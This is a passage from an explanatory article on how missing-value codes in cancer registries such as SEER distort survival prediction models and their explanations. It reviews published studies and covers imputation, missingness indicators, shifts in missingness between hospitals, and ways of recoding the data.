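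Wang and colleagues interpret a missing score as a sign that the patient was too ill for a biopsy or had an incomplete work-up. Patients without a score were older, had higher PSA levels and more often had cancer in organs such as the liver. Wang and colleagues call the category a healthcare-process marker whose meaning depends on local practice, and they advise recalibrating the model before using it elsewhere.

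They also tested how much the category mattered. The model's AUC was 0.701 for all patients and 0.697 when they replaced unknown Gleason scores and PSA levels with the most common category. This comparison is a better guide to the category's contribution than the AUC of 0.685 for patients with a Gleason score, which covers a different group of patients. A feature can therefore rank second by SHAP and add little to accuracy, since other features may carry much of the same information. The replacement may also have preserved part of the signal, because the most common recorded Gleason score was 9, which also indicates high risk.

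*Development and validation of machine learning model to predict early death* (Maihemuti, Kamaierjiang and colleagues, 2025) used SEER data on 1,547 patients whose melanoma had spread to the brain to predict death within three months. It drew a biological finding from an incomplete variable, ulceration, which is a break in the skin over the tumour.

| Ulceration | Patients | Share of patients | Died within three months |
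|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | 283 | 18.3% | 26.5% |
| Present | 79 | 5.1% | 40.5% |
| Unknown | 1,185 | 76.6% | 37.7% |

Maihemuti and colleagues turned a logistic regression for deaths from the cancer into a nomogram, a chart on which a doctor adds up points for each characteristic. Ulceration contributed most. In the discussion, they link it to rapid progression and describe it as important in promoting early death.

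Their data give some support for this. After adjustment, patients with ulceration had 2.78 times the odds of early cancer death of patients without it, though the confidence interval runs from 1.35 to 5.74. But the odds were also 1.86 times as high when ulceration was unknown. Of the 531 patients who died early from the cancer, 32 had recorded ulceration and 429 had no information on it. A nomogram gives the longest scale to the variable with the widest range of effects, however few patients are at the far end. Here, the small group with recorded ulceration determined the length of the scale, while ulceration status was unknown for three-quarters of all patients.

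The treatment fields in the same study could lead to bad advice. SHAP ranked chemotherapy and the number of months from diagnosis to treatment among the four most important features in all seven models. Of the patients coded "no/unknown" for chemotherapy, 42 per cent died within three months, compared with 21 per cent of those coded "yes". Some patients in the first group may have died before chemotherapy could begin, and others may have received treatment that the registry did not record.

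The odds of early death for patients who began treatment a month or more after diagnosis were 0.60 times those for patients with a recorded wait of zero months. A simple explanation is that patients must survive a month to start treatment that late, so the result need not mean that doctors should delay treatment. Maihemuti and colleagues do not recommend delay, but they do suggest that the models could guide decisions between aggressive and palliative care.

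*GCE*, a study of survival with cardiac sarcoma, a rare heart cancer, treats similar fields more cautiously. Surgery ranked third by SHAP, but the study avoids interpreting patterns in the treatment fields as causal effects. It also adds up the SHAP values of the encoded columns into one figure per clinical variable. This makes a chart easier to read, but if a variable has an "unknown" column, the total doesn't show how much of the variable's importance comes from that column. For example, Wang and colleagues' second-ranked feature would be included in a bar labelled "Gleason score".

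Unknown categories can remain even when a paper reports removing missing data. In *Machine learning-driven prognostic prediction model for composite small cell lung cancer*, Li (2025) removed 15 incomplete records and trained models on the other 1,230. Of these patients, 102 still had TX, meaning doctors could not assess the tumour, and 50 had NX, meaning they could not assess the lymph nodes. The fields for surgery, radiotherapy, chemotherapy and spread to other organs all had a "no/unknown" category.

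Li gives a single adjusted hazard ratio of 1.226 for the N column, which suggests that the analysis treated the categories as consecutive numbers. If NX followed N3, the highest category, the estimated hazard for patients with unassessed nodes would be 1.226⁴, or about 2.3, times that for patients with no cancerous nodes. This is an inference, because the paper does not give the numeric codes. N stage and T stage come first in the paper's list of key factors from SHAP.

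Testing whether a model remains accurate does not show how to interpret its explanation. In *Machine learning algorithms for individualized prediction of prognosis*, a study of breast cancer that had spread to the liver, tumour grade was unknown for 38.2 per cent of patients. Random forests retrained without these patients performed comparably, with AUCs of 0.741 to 0.831 in the internal test group. The models therefore did not need these patients to predict well, but the comparison gives no information about the SHAP values of the original models, in which chemotherapy ranked among the most important features.

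### Models whose curves reveal the codes

Some models show the effect of a code without a separate explanation method. A generalised additive model calculates a separate contribution for each feature and adds them up:

g(expected outcome) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

For a yes/no outcome, g converts a probability into log-odds. Each function f depends on one feature, so researchers can plot it as a curve and see what the model does at every value. In *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2023) used explainable boosting machines, which build these curves from many small trees and so allow sudden jumps that a smooth curve would hide.

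One dataset covered deaths from pneumonia. Heart rate was missing for 91 per cent of patients and was coded as 0. Nobody had a recorded heart rate between 38 and 125, apparently because staff recorded only abnormal values. The model learned a contribution of −0.04 at zero, where the patients with normal heart rates were. Across the empty normal range, it filled in a contribution of +0.22 from the abnormal values on either side.

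The model could still predict well for patients from the same source, because all those with normal heart rates had a 0 in the data. But if a hospital entered a real heart rate of 80, the model would put the patient's odds of death about 30 per cent higher than if the entry were 0. Chen and colleagues expect most other kinds of model to make the same mistake with these data. They report that previous users of the dataset had not noticed the problem.

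Another example is the P/F ratio in intensive-care patients, which measures how well the lungs transfer oxygen to the blood. Low values mean poor lung function, and values around 1,000 are healthy. The ratio was missing for 60 per cent of patients, often because a simple check had suggested that their oxygen was normal. The dataset replaced the missing values with the mean of the recorded ones, about 323. The risk curve dipped sharply at 323 and was higher on both sides. On a SHAP chart, the patients with missing values would appear to have moderately poor lung function and a surprisingly low risk.

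This error is more dangerous than the one at heart rate zero because some patients really do have ratios near 323. They are at elevated risk, but the model gives them the low risk of patients without a measurement. Chen and colleagues tried two more advanced imputation methods, random forests and nearest neighbours, but both filled in values well below 1,000 for patients whose lungs were probably healthy. This lowered the predicted risk over a wider range of ratios, from 0 to about 800, without the sharp dip that had exposed the fault.

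Chen and colleagues did not use cancer registry data, but an additive model trained on SEER's node field should show a jump at code 98, above the highest real counts. A researcher could see that this jump is separate from the slope among the real counts, but would still need to know how doctors and registrars work to explain why patients with the code die sooner or later than others.

An older pneumonia case shows why that knowledge matters even when every value is correct. Rich Caruana, one of Chen's co-authors, described it in 2015. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to help decide which pneumonia patients needed hospital care. One learned the rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. Hospitals often sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment lowered their death rate. A model that used the rule to send them home would have denied them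 that treatment. The researchers decided against the most accurate model, a neural network, because it might have learned similar rules that nobody could see.

Doctors questioned the asthma rule because it contradicted what they knew about the disease. The raised risk at normal heart rates and the dip at a P/F ratio of 323 were suspicious for the same reason. Code 98 often produces no such contradiction. If it raises the predicted risk, the chart appears to link many cancerous nodes with early death, as cancer doctors would expect.

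## When missingness is a fair predictor and when it fails

Even when code 98 is explained correctly, whether a survival model should use it remains an open question. Some statisticians treat missing values in a medical record as information like any other. Others want to keep that information out of the model, because it reflects how one institution works, and institutions change. The two sides mostly agree on the mathematics but disagree about how far to rely on the pattern of missing values staying the same.

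### The case for using the gaps

Doctors usually have a reason for not ordering a test. Groenwold (2020), in *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems*, gives the example of a family doctor who has never measured a patient's cholesterol, probably because the patient seemed to be at low risk. The missing value then suggests a better outlook than a measured one, whatever the measurement might have been. Groenwold also cites a study of common laboratory tests in which the time of the request often predicted death within three years better than the result did. In intensive care, *A New Insight Into Missing Data in Intensive Care Unit Patient Profiles* found that adding missingness indicators to the recorded measurements can improve predictions of death.

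A prediction can be useful even if none of its inputs causes the outcome. If a surgeon leaves the lymph nodes in place because a patient looks frail, code 98 may be the only sign of that judgement in the registry file, and a model built without the code loses that information.

Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima (2026), in *Prediction with Missing Data*, separate two quantities that a model might estimate:

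- P(Y | Xₒ), the probability of the outcome Y given the recorded values Xₒ
- P(Y | Xₒ, M), the same probability given also M, the list of which fields are missing

In the example of 1,000 invented patients, 200 have code 98, and 70 per cent of them die. Of the other 800, half have no cancerous nodes and a death rate of 20 per cent, and half have at least one and a death rate of 40 per cent. For a patient with code 98, the predicted probability of death is 70 per cent if the prediction uses M and 38 per cent, the average for all 1,000 patients, if it ignores M.

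For a patient with a real count of 0, the probability of death that uses M is 20 per cent, which can be read directly from the file. The probability that ignores M is the death rate among all patients without cancerous nodes, including those whose nodes nobody examined. That rate is 20 per cent if all 200 unexamined patients had cancerous nodes, and 37 per cent (220 deaths among 600 patients) if none did. An analyst cannot tell from the file which is right, so building a model that ignores the gaps requires an assumption about the missing values.

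Catoire and colleagues confirmed this in simulations with five patterns of missing data. In two, the gaps carried no extra information and the two probabilities were equal. In the other three, the best possible prediction that used the gaps had a lower error than the best one that ignored them. Multiple imputation, a standard way of filling gaps that is meant to ignore the pattern, failed to reproduce the best prediction that ignored the gaps in two of those three. Training a separate model for each combination of missing fields came close to the best possible prediction every time. Fletcher Mercaldo and Blume (2018) had shown in *Missing data and prediction* that this method keeps its accuracy even when values are missing not at random.

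### The case for withholding them

All these results assume that values go missing in the same way after training as in the training data. Van Smeden, Groenwold and Moons (2020), in *A cautionary note on the use of the missing indicator method*, urge caution for this reason. *Imputation and Missing Indicators for handling missing data* (2022), a simulation study that reports their argument, calls the assumption generally dubious, especially for routinely collected health data. The review *Informative presence and observation in routine health data* warns that models with missingness indicators may not carry over to places with different measurement protocols, but sees no such problem where the setting stays the same.

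Groenwold tested what happens when the pattern of missing data changes, using 20,000 simulated patients with two risk factors. The data included the first factor for about half the patients and the second for none. Both factors influenced whether the first was missing, and patients missing it had a lower risk than the rest. The table shows the AUC of two models in a second group of 20,000, under four patterns of missing data.

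| Pattern in the second group | With a missingness indicator | With multiple imputation |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 0.699 | 0.622 |
| No values missing | 0.663 | 0.663 |
| A random half missing | 0.541 | 0.663 |
| All values missing | 0.500 | not possible |

With the original pattern of missing values, the model using the missingness indicator did better than a model trained and tested on complete data, which reached 0.663, because the gaps contained information about the second risk factor. When the gaps became random, the model with the indicator was barely better than chance.

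The 0.663 for multiple imputation with random gaps is probably too favourable, because Groenwold's imputation used the outcome, which is unknown at the time of a real prediction. The 2022 simulation study advises omitting the outcome when filling gaps for a new patient.

The indicator model in the second row failed in a different way. When no values were missing, it still ranked patients as well as the other models did, but its predicted risks were 10 percentage points too high on average. It had learned the effect of a recorded value from patients who were at higher risk than those with missing values. This matters for simple calculators that require a doctor to fill in every field. *Imputation and Missing Indicators for handling missing data* recommends against indicators in that situation if missingness in the training data depended on the outcome.

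### Code 98 at another hospital

In the 1,000-patient example, a model that uses only whether a patient has code 98 predicts a 70 per cent risk for patients with the code and 30 per cent for the rest. Its AUC is 0.64 in the setting where it was trained.

Suppose a second hospital adopts the model. Its surgeons also leave the nodes unexamined in 200 of 1,000 patients, but for reasons unrelated to prognosis, such as which surgeon is on duty. As before, 38 per cent of all patients die.

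| | Patients | Predicted deaths | Actual deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code 98 | 200 | 140 (70%) | 76 (38%) |
| Nodes examined | 800 | 240 (30%) | 304 (38%) |
| All | 1,000 | 380 (38%) | 380 (38%) |

The code now appears in the records of 20 per cent of patients who died and 20 per cent of those who survived, so its AUC is 0.5. The totals in the last row still match exactly, so a hospital that compares only the average prediction with the overall death rate would find nothing wrong.

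The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of death and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival), so lower is better. A model that ignores the code and predicts 38 per cent for everyone scores 0.236 at both hospitals. The model that uses the code scores 0.210 at the first hospital, where the pattern holds, and 0.261 at the second, where it disappears. Using the code therefore worsens the score at the second hospital by about as much as it improves it at the first.

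Most real cases will lie between these two. Let δ be the true difference in death rates at the new hospital between patients with and without the code. In training it was 0.4. If the share of patients with the code and the overall death rate stay the same, the avoidable error is:

- 0.16 × (0.4 − δ)² for the model that uses the code
- 0.16 × δ² for the model that ignores it

The factor 0.16 is the product of the two groups' shares, 0.2 and 0.8. Using the code gives the lower error as long as δ is above 0.2, half its original size, so the code can still help after its link to death has weakened considerably.

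The association between the code and death can also reverse. If the new hospital's surgeons skip node removal mainly in healthy patients with small tumours, perhaps 10 per cent of patients with code 98 die, compared with 45 per cent of the others. The code's AUC is then 0.38, and reversing the model's predictions would rank patients better.

### Three conditions

A missing-value code is a fair predictor if the user knows it at the time of the prediction, if it arises for the same reasons as in the training data, and if the model's output does not change which patients receive the code. Registry codes differ widely in how well they meet these conditions.

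| Code | Known at the prediction | Same reasons in use | Unaffected by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98, prediction after surgery | Yes | If surgeons follow similar practice | Yes, unless the model also guides surgery |
| 98, prediction before surgery | No | – | No, if the model guides surgery |
| "Unknown" stage | Sometimes | If hospitals stage and record equally well | Usually |
| Blank in a discontinued field | Yes | No | Yes |
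| 888, nodes not applicable to this cancer | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Blanks in discontinued fields fail the second condition badly. SEER's older tumour-size field ended with cases from 2015, so it is blank for every new patient. If the recent patients in a training file, for whom the field is blank, are all labelled "died", a model trained on that file would predict death for every new patient.

The third condition concerns what Groenwold calls "the curse of knowing". Once doctors learn that a missing measurement affects the predicted risk, they may change when they measure, which changes what a missing value indicates about the patient. Suppose a surgeon consults a model that predicts a 70 per cent risk for code 98 and 20 per cent for a real count of 0. Removing and examining a single healthy node would cut the patient's predicted risk by 50 percentage points without changing the disease. If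 many surgeons did this, the patients who still had code 98 would no longer resemble those in the training data.

Groenwold expects measurement habits to stay more stable if software flags high-risk patients automatically, because staff may never learn which inputs it uses, whereas a printed score chart shows them the predictors. Automatic flagging is an awkward trade, since it protects the model by keeping its users uninformed.

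*Imputation and Missing Indicators for Handling Missing Longitudinal Data* adds the objection that a model may only repeat a suspicion the doctor already had. For example, a surgeon who left the lymph nodes in place because the patient was frail learns little from a prediction based on that decision. The prediction could still be useful to an oncologist who meets the patient later, or to a health planner.

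### How missingness shifts between places and years

Cancer data do not automatically satisfy the second condition, because the share of patients with missing data varied widely between areas of England and fell over the years in the National Cancer Database. Those figures do not measure how much accuracy a survival model loses when it is trained on one registry and used on another.

Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022) studied this type of change mathematically in *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift*. In a missingness shift, patients' true features and outcomes follow the same distribution in two places, and only the process that creates the gaps differs. Their example comes from a US healthcare provider whose records marked 40.5 per cent of 121,329 adults as vaccinated against COVID-19. The true figure for adults in the region was between 75.7 and 90.3 per cent. Many people had probably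 been vaccinated elsewhere, such as at a pharmacy. If the provider added a vaccination question to its intake form, the recorded rate would jump without any change in the patients.

Marking missing values protects against some of these shifts. Zhou and colleagues prove that if every missing value is marked, and values go missing at random or depending only on features that are always recorded, the best prediction for a given record is the same in both places, so more missing values alone do no harm. Code 98 is such a marker, but the proof does not cover a surgeon's decision based on frailty that the registry never recorded.

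Even random gaps can cause prediction errors when no separate code marks them as missing. SEER's chemotherapy field, for example, uses 0 for both "no" and "unknown". Suppose two registries each have 1,000 patients, 500 of whom received chemotherapy, and in both registries 30 per cent of treated and 60 per cent of untreated patients die. If the first registry records 68 per cent of the treatments, it has 660 zeros, of which 160 are wrong, and 53 per cent of the patients with a 0 die. If the second records 95 per cent, it has 525 zeros, of which 25 are wrong, and 59 per cent of those patients die. A model trained on the first registry's data would underestimate the risk of death for patients with a 0 in the second by 6 percentage points.

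The damage can be far greater. Zhou and colleagues describe two columns that hold the same measurement, with missing values stored as 0. In the training data, the first column is almost always missing and the second almost always recorded, but in the new setting the pattern is reversed. A linear model learns to rely on the second column, so it predicts no better there than guessing the average outcome. In another of their examples, a linear model can do worse than that guess by an arbitrarily large margin. SEER moved tumour size from one field to another for cases from 2016 onwards, so an analyst who replaces the blanks with 0 and trains only on older cases would create much the same situation.

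Zhou and colleagues also derive a correction for linear models. It compares how often each feature is non-zero in the two places (34 against 47.5 per cent in the chemotherapy example) and does not require the true rates of missing data. However, it assumes that treatments are missing from registries at random, which is not true of SEER, so the correction could remove only part of the error.

The outcome may also be more common in one place than in another. *Multimodal domain adaptation under label shift and blockwise missing modalities* (2026) covers data pooled from several hospitals or periods, where some sources lack whole blocks of data. It warns that simple pooling may produce poorly calibrated predictions, and that analysts cannot correct for the missing blocks and the different outcome rates separately. Registry files have similar missing blocks, such as the fields SEER lacks for particular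 states and years.

### ITU-DESC, a model that hides the gaps

Kavaklı and Tek put withholding into practice in ITU-DESC, a dementia risk score named after Istanbul Technical University. They used data from the UK Biobank, which recruited people aged 40 to 69 at 22 centres between 2006 and 2010. The study followed 500,410 participants without dementia at the start for a median of 16.6 years, and 11,380 of them developed it.

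Kavaklı and Tek first recoded almost four million non-answers in 1,336 UK Biobank variables as missing. The codes for these non-answers were much like those in SEER. The UK Biobank stores answers such as "Do not know" as ordinary numbers, often −1, which a model could group with a genuine 0. In one timed cognitive test, 0 means that the participant did not finish, but it looks like the fastest possible time. They deliberately kept one code, a number below any real age that is entered for "mother's age at death" when the mother was still alive. No true value exists in that case, and the code records a fact about the participant's family.

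Kavaklı and Tek then filled every gap with a random draw from the recorded values, a method called random hot-deck imputation. The filled-in values follow the same distribution as the real ones, so a model has no blank, constant or unusual spike to detect. They decided against methods that estimate a missing value from the person's other data, partly because those estimates could preserve the pattern of which measurements each person had.

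The random draws made the choice of predictors unstable. Kavaklı and Tek ran the whole selection ten times on 7,977 candidate features and got between 40 and 59 features each time. They kept the 38 that appeared in at least eight runs. The final model reached an AUC of 0.853 in the test group, compared with 0.841 for the best existing score under the same imputation.

Age was recorded for everyone. Each of the other 37 predictors was missing more often in people who later developed dementia, and for 33 of them this association remained after adjustment for age, sex, education, deprivation and other factors. The association was strongest for the cognitive test mentioned above. The time for its second round was missing for 10.2 per cent of people who developed dementia and 3.8 per cent of those who did not. The association was weaker for missing blood tests.

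This pattern partly supports both sides. Failing to finish a cognitive test may be an early sign of decline, and a doctor would want a model to use that sign wherever it occurs. A missing blood sample may reflect how an assessment centre was run more than the participant's health. Kavaklı and Tek could not reliably distinguish these two kinds of missingness in advance, so they withheld both from the model.

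In the 1,000-patient example, replacing code 98 with random values would make the model less accurate. The 200 patients with code 98 would receive counts drawn from the other 800, so about 100 would get a 0 and 100 a count of one or more. A model would then find 150 deaths among the 500 patients with a 0 and 230 among the 500 with a higher count. It would predict risks of 30 and 46 per cent, although the true rates among patients with examined nodes are 20 and 40 per cent. The AUC would fall from 0.70 with the code to 0.58 without it. The analyst would also have to fill in the field for nodes examined, because a 00 there identifies the patients who had code 98. Stempfle, Matsson and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction Models That Learn to Avoid Missing Values*, instead train models that rarely need a missing field.

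### How much the gaps add, and whether that applies to registries

The dementia study's best evidence on how much withholding missingness reduces performance comes from the existing score, which reached 0.847 with native handling of missing values and 0.841 with random values instead. The difference of 0.006 means 6 more pairs ranked correctly out of every 1,000. The confidence interval for the lower figure runs from 0.831 to 0.851, though a direct comparison on the same participants would be more precise than that range suggests. Still, the difference is not trivial compared with the other results. ITU-DESC's lead over the existing score is about 0.013 when both use random values, and would have been about 0.006 if the existing score had kept native handling.

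The test also favours models that use missingness, because the test participants came from the same cohort as the training data and had the same pattern of missing data. Withholding that pattern from a model could therefore bring no benefit in this test. ITU-DESC was designed to hold up better in other populations than a model with native handling of missing values, but this remains untested.

In the UK Biobank, 61.7 per cent of participants who developed dementia lacked at least one of the 38 predictors, compared with 50.3 per cent of the others. By a rough calculation, a single yes/no flag for incomplete data would have an AUC of 0.56, the same as the earlier estimate for breast cancer in SEER. A flag of that strength might add only a few thousandths to the AUC of a model that already includes age and other strong predictors.

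When Wang and colleagues replaced the unknown values in their SEER prostate cancer model, its AUC fell by only 0.004.

There are also reasons to expect registry codes to predict more. The UK Biobank examined volunteers years before most of them fell ill, whereas some registry codes result from the death they predict. Many registry fields are missing far more often, too. Ulceration was unknown for about three-quarters of patients in the melanoma study, while most of ITU-DESC's predictors were missing for less than 10 per cent of participants. The 0.006 applies to one dementia score in one cohort, and the figure for a SEER survival model could be several times larger or close to zero.

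### Patients with thin records

Missing data are more common in some groups than in others. In the UK Biobank, participants with incomplete data were on average a year older than the others, lived in more deprived areas and had less education, much like the patients with missing data in SEER. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of consensus recommendations, gives one mechanism: people in poverty may be less able to afford travel to hospital appointments, so their routine data have more gaps.

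A prediction based on a missing-value code can match the death rate of a group but misstate the risk of nearly every patient in it. Suppose that 120 of the 200 patients with code 98 were too frail for a larger operation, and 90 per cent of them die. The other 80 went to small hospitals where surgeons seldom remove nodes, and 40 per cent of them die. In total, 140 patients die, or 70 per cent, as the model predicts. But the model overestimates the risk of each patient from the small hospitals by 30 percentage points because of where they were treated.

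The harm to patients whose risk the model overestimates depends on how the hospital uses the prediction. If a high predicted risk brings extra visits and support, these patients benefit from the error, while the frail patients, whose risk the model puts 20 points too low, may get less than they need. If doctors use the prediction to choose between aggressive and palliative care, overestimating the risk could deny a patient a treatment that would have worked. Any resulting deaths would enter the next release of the registry and make the missing-value code look more predictive.

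Hiding the missing-value code from a model can also harm patients. A model that gives all 200 patients the average risk of 38 per cent is nearly right for the other 80, but it gives the 120 frail patients less than half their true risk. Where poor access to care shortens lives, a model without the code may also fail to identify the people who most need help. To distinguish the two groups, a model would need data on why each value is missing, such as a measure of frailty or the hospital's usual practice.

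The consensus recommendations are that dataset publishers describe how much data is missing, why, and how this differs between groups of patients. For SEER, researchers can calculate the amounts and differences from the files, but explaining why data is missing is harder, as White and colleagues found.

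## Recoding the data and constraining the model

Readers of a published SEER model can seldom check what the researchers did with codes such as 98, because few researchers share the programs they used to prepare their data. An analyst can avoid most of the problems with these codes by recoding the data before training. Some researchers also restrict what the model can learn, but this can make the model worse if the codes are still in the data.

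### What published studies report

Collins, Dhiman and Tsegaye (2026), in *A critical review of clinical prediction models in oncology: is this SEERious research?*, reviewed 436 studies that built prediction models from SEER data and were published between January and August 2023. Only 13 per cent followed a reporting guideline, 3 per cent mentioned a study protocol, and 87 per cent did not discuss whether SEER suited their purpose. In 94 per cent of the studies, the first author was at a Chinese institution, but only 22 per cent of those studies tested the model on Chinese patients. A wider search found that the number of SEER prediction studies rose from 37 in 2016 to more than 700 in 2023. These counts do not cover missing-value codes, but researchers who do not discuss whether SEER suits their purpose probably give the codes little thought.

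*The application of random forest-based models in prognostication of gastrointestinal tract malignancies* found that 27 of 86 studies briefly noted how they handled missing data. Chen and Cummings cite a review of 152 machine-learning prediction studies in medicine, of which 56 reported nothing about missing data and only seven suggested why data were missing.

Chen and Cummings's survey described two invented datasets, each with 10,000 rows and 100 columns. In the first, ten columns were each missing 10 per cent of their values, and 21 per cent of participants considered deleting the incomplete rows. In the second, thirty columns were each missing 30 per cent, and 6 per cent of participants still considered it. One wrote that they could "still get away with dropping the rows". If the gaps in different columns are independent, deletion would keep 35 per cent of the rows (0.9¹⁰) in the first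 dataset and, on average, less than one row (10,000 × 0.7³⁰) in the second. Participants with more experience did not make better-informed choices.

Hegselmann, Greulich and colleagues (2018), in *Reproducible Survival Prediction with SEER Cancer Data*, reviewed 34 machine-learning studies of survival in SEER. Only one study had published its code, and they could not run it. No two research groups had used the same set of patients. Code sharing has remained rare across medicine. OncLive's *AI-Assisted Scoping Review of Code Sharing in Clinical Prediction Model Research* (2026) describes a review of about 4,000 studies, of which 12 per cent had shared code, and that code was rarely reproducible.

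Hegselmann and colleagues then built a reproducible example. Privacy rules prevented them from publishing patient records, so they published their code and the SEER*Stat settings file that selects the same patients. Their data covered 275,167 breast cancers and 229,011 lung cancers diagnosed from 2004 to 2009. They prepared the inputs in two ways. The plain version treated every value as a number, including codes such as 999 for unknown tumour size. In the recoded version, they replaced such a code with 0 and marked it in a separate yes/no column. They also gave each value of a categorical field, such as stage, its own column.

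| AUC | Logistic regression, plain | Logistic regression, recoded | Neural network, plain | Neural network, recoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, 1 year | 0.938 | 0.944 | 0.938 | 0.939 |
| Breast cancer, 5 years | 0.881 | 0.902 | 0.900 | 0.904 |
| Lung cancer, 1 year | 0.821 | 0.842 | 0.835 | 0.845 |
| Lung cancer, 5 years | 0.893 | 0.910 | 0.903 | 0.908 |

Recoding helped logistic regression more than the neural network in all four tasks, as expected, because the codes distort linear models more. Hegselmann and colleagues did not test the two changes separately, so the gains may come mostly from the categorical fields. A higher AUC also does not show that the recoded model relies less on the codes, because separate columns make them easier to use.

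### Fixing the time of prediction

Recoding starts with deciding when the model will be used, because this determines which patients and fields belong in the training data. If a model will predict survival once the pathology report after surgery is complete, the training data should include only patients who had surgery and were alive at that point. The node counts can stay, since they are known by then.

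The analyst next removes fields that contain information from after diagnosis. One is the sequence number, which SEER changes if the patient develops another cancer. Hegselmann and colleagues cut their data from 133 fields to 108 by removing identifiers, duplicate fields and, after consulting SEER staff, treatment fields and information added after diagnosis. They warn that they may have missed some fields that leak the outcome.

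A field can also mix information from before and after the time of prediction. In *ARMD-Predict*, Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues (2026) used 7.5 million test results from four US academic medical centres to build models that predict, before the laboratory has tested it, whether an antibiotic will work against an infection. The data gave the time since each event in whole days, so a 0 could mean that the patient received an antibiotic either before or after the doctor ordered the test. The researchers therefore dropped all same-day records.

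Before this change, 53.8 per cent of the orders at Stanford appeared to come from patients who had received an antibiotic that day. The change raised the median time since the last antibiotic from 0 to 70 days. SEER records survival time in months, so the order of events is even harder to establish for patients who died soon after diagnosis.

### Separating values from reasons

The analyst can now look up each code in the codebook for the year of diagnosis and split every field into two columns. One holds the value, if there is one, and the other holds a status that explains any gap. The table shows five invented patients. The three columns after the patient's diagnosis show the original data, and the last four show the recoded data.

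| Patient | Size, 2004–2015 field | Size, field from 2016 | Nodes positive | Size (mm) | Size status | Node count | Node status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: colon, 2012 | 045 | blank | 03 | 45 | measured | 3 | counted |
| B: colon, 2014 | 999 | blank | 98 | – | unknown | – | not examined |
| C: breast, 2013 | 992 | blank | 97 | – | under 2 cm | – | positive, number unknown |
| D: brain, 2015 | 030 | blank | 99 | 30 | measured | – | not applicable |
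| E: colon, 2017 | blank | 030 | 00 | 30 | measured | 0 | counted |

After recoding, patient B's size and node count are blank, and the status columns record the size as unknown and the nodes as not examined.

Patient C's codes record a tumour under 2 centimetres and cancer in the lymph nodes. Replacing the codes with blanks alone would lose both facts, but the status columns preserve them for later steps. For example, the estimate of C's missing node count can be restricted to one or more.

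Patient D's code of 99 can mean either "unknown" or "not applicable", so the analyst also has to check the type of cancer. D has a brain tumour and so, unlike B, never had a node count to estimate. This problem does not arise in a model for colon cancer alone, since node counts apply to all its patients.

Patient E's tumor size is in the newer field. Merging the two fields removes the blanks, which would otherwise indicate to the model when the patient's cancer was diagnosed. For the same reason, the recoded data should not have a "field not in use" status. If a discontinued field has no successor with the same meaning, the analyst can drop it or limit the study to the years it covers.

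This method cannot separate "no" from "unknown" in a default code such as the 0 in SEER's chemotherapy field. The best an analyst can do is rename the category "none recorded". *Development and validation of a prognostic nomogram*, a study of mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining around internal organs, acknowledges that "no" and "unknown" are hard to distinguish in SEER. It then lists ways to handle missing values, such as deleting them or estimating them from similar patients. These methods only work if the analyst knows which values are missing, so they do not help with a 0 that might be a real "no".

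### Four ways to treat the blanks

After replacing the missing-value codes with blanks, the analyst has to decide how to handle them and whether the model may use the status columns. The table compares four common methods.

| Method | What it assumes | What it loses | What the model can still use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping incomplete records | Future patients will have complete records and resemble the patients who remain | Every patient with a gap | Nothing about the gaps in those fields |
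| "Unknown" category | Gaps arise for the same reasons in training and in use | Differences within each band, if the analyst groups numbers into bands | Which patients have a gap |
| Multiple imputation | Other recorded data account for the pattern of gaps | The reason for each gap | Traces of the gaps in related fields |
| Missingness indicators | Gaps arise for the same reasons in training and in use | Simplicity, since each incomplete field needs another column | Which patients have a gap |

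Dropping records changes who is in the study. In the earlier example of 1,000 invented patients, dropping the 200 with code 98 lowers the death rate from 38 to 30 per cent. The model can still be accurate for patients with examined nodes, but it makes no prediction for the rest. According to The ASCO Post's *Study Shows Potential Missing Patient Information in SEER Database*, incomplete SEER records are a particular concern for patients with advanced cancer, who are more likely to attend community, rural and safety-net hospitals.

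A model that requires complete data can fail for many patients. In *Transfer Learning and Machine Learning for Training Five Year Survival Prognostic Models*, Pilgram, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied PREDICT v3, an existing breast cancer calculator, to patients from a clinical trial. The calculator gave no valid prediction for about a quarter of them because information was missing.

Pilgram and colleagues trained new models on data from the same trial. They did not estimate the missing values because they could not tell why some patients had no result for the progesterone receptor, a protein that helps to classify breast tumours. The pathologist might have found the result ambiguous, or someone might have forgotten to enter it. They instead used tree-based models that accept blanks, which gave every patient a prediction. This avoids an assumption about why values are missing, but such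 models can also learn from the gaps, so it assumes that the gaps will mean the same in future patients.

An "unknown" category suits fields that are already categorical, such as grade. For node counts, the analyst would first have to create bands such as 0, 1–3, and 4 or more. The model would then treat a patient with four cancerous nodes the same as one with twenty.

Multiple imputation avoids bands. It uses the patients' other data to estimate a range of plausible values for each blank, then draws from that range repeatedly to create several complete datasets. The analyst trains a model on each dataset and averages the predictions, so the result reflects some of the uncertainty about the missing values. But if surgeons left nodes in place because the nodes looked cancerous, and the file does not record this, the estimated counts will be too low. Like random hot-deck imputation, the method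 must also cover related fields, since a 00 under "nodes examined" would still identify patient B.

Missingness indicators keep the numbers and add a yes/no column for each incomplete field. In a linear model, the node count then contributes:

β₁x + β₂m

Here x is the node count, m is 1 if the count is missing and 0 otherwise, and the analyst fills each missing x with a constant c. Every patient with a missing count receives β₁c + β₂. For any c, training can adjust β₂ to fit this total to the data, so β₁ depends only on the recorded counts.

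In the earlier Cox example, each node raised the hazard by 6 per cent, which gives a β₁ of 0.058, and patients with code 98 had 2.5 times the hazard of patients with no cancerous nodes. If c is 0, β₂ is ln(2.5), or 0.92. If the analyst leaves the 98s in the column, β₂ is 0.92 − 98 × 0.058, or about −4.8, and the predictions are the same. But the second version is harder to interpret, because the negative coefficient makes code 98 look protective when these patients have a higher risk. The two versions also give different predictions if the model penalises large coefficients, so a fill value within the normal range is safer.

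If the status meets the conditions for a fair predictor, the analyst can include it in the model as an indicator or an "unknown" category. Otherwise, the analyst should impute the values where a true value exists and withhold the status columns from the model. Dropping records that lack a measurement makes sense if every future patient will have it, as when a hospital uses the model only after counting the nodes.

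### Keeping test patients separate and recording the rules

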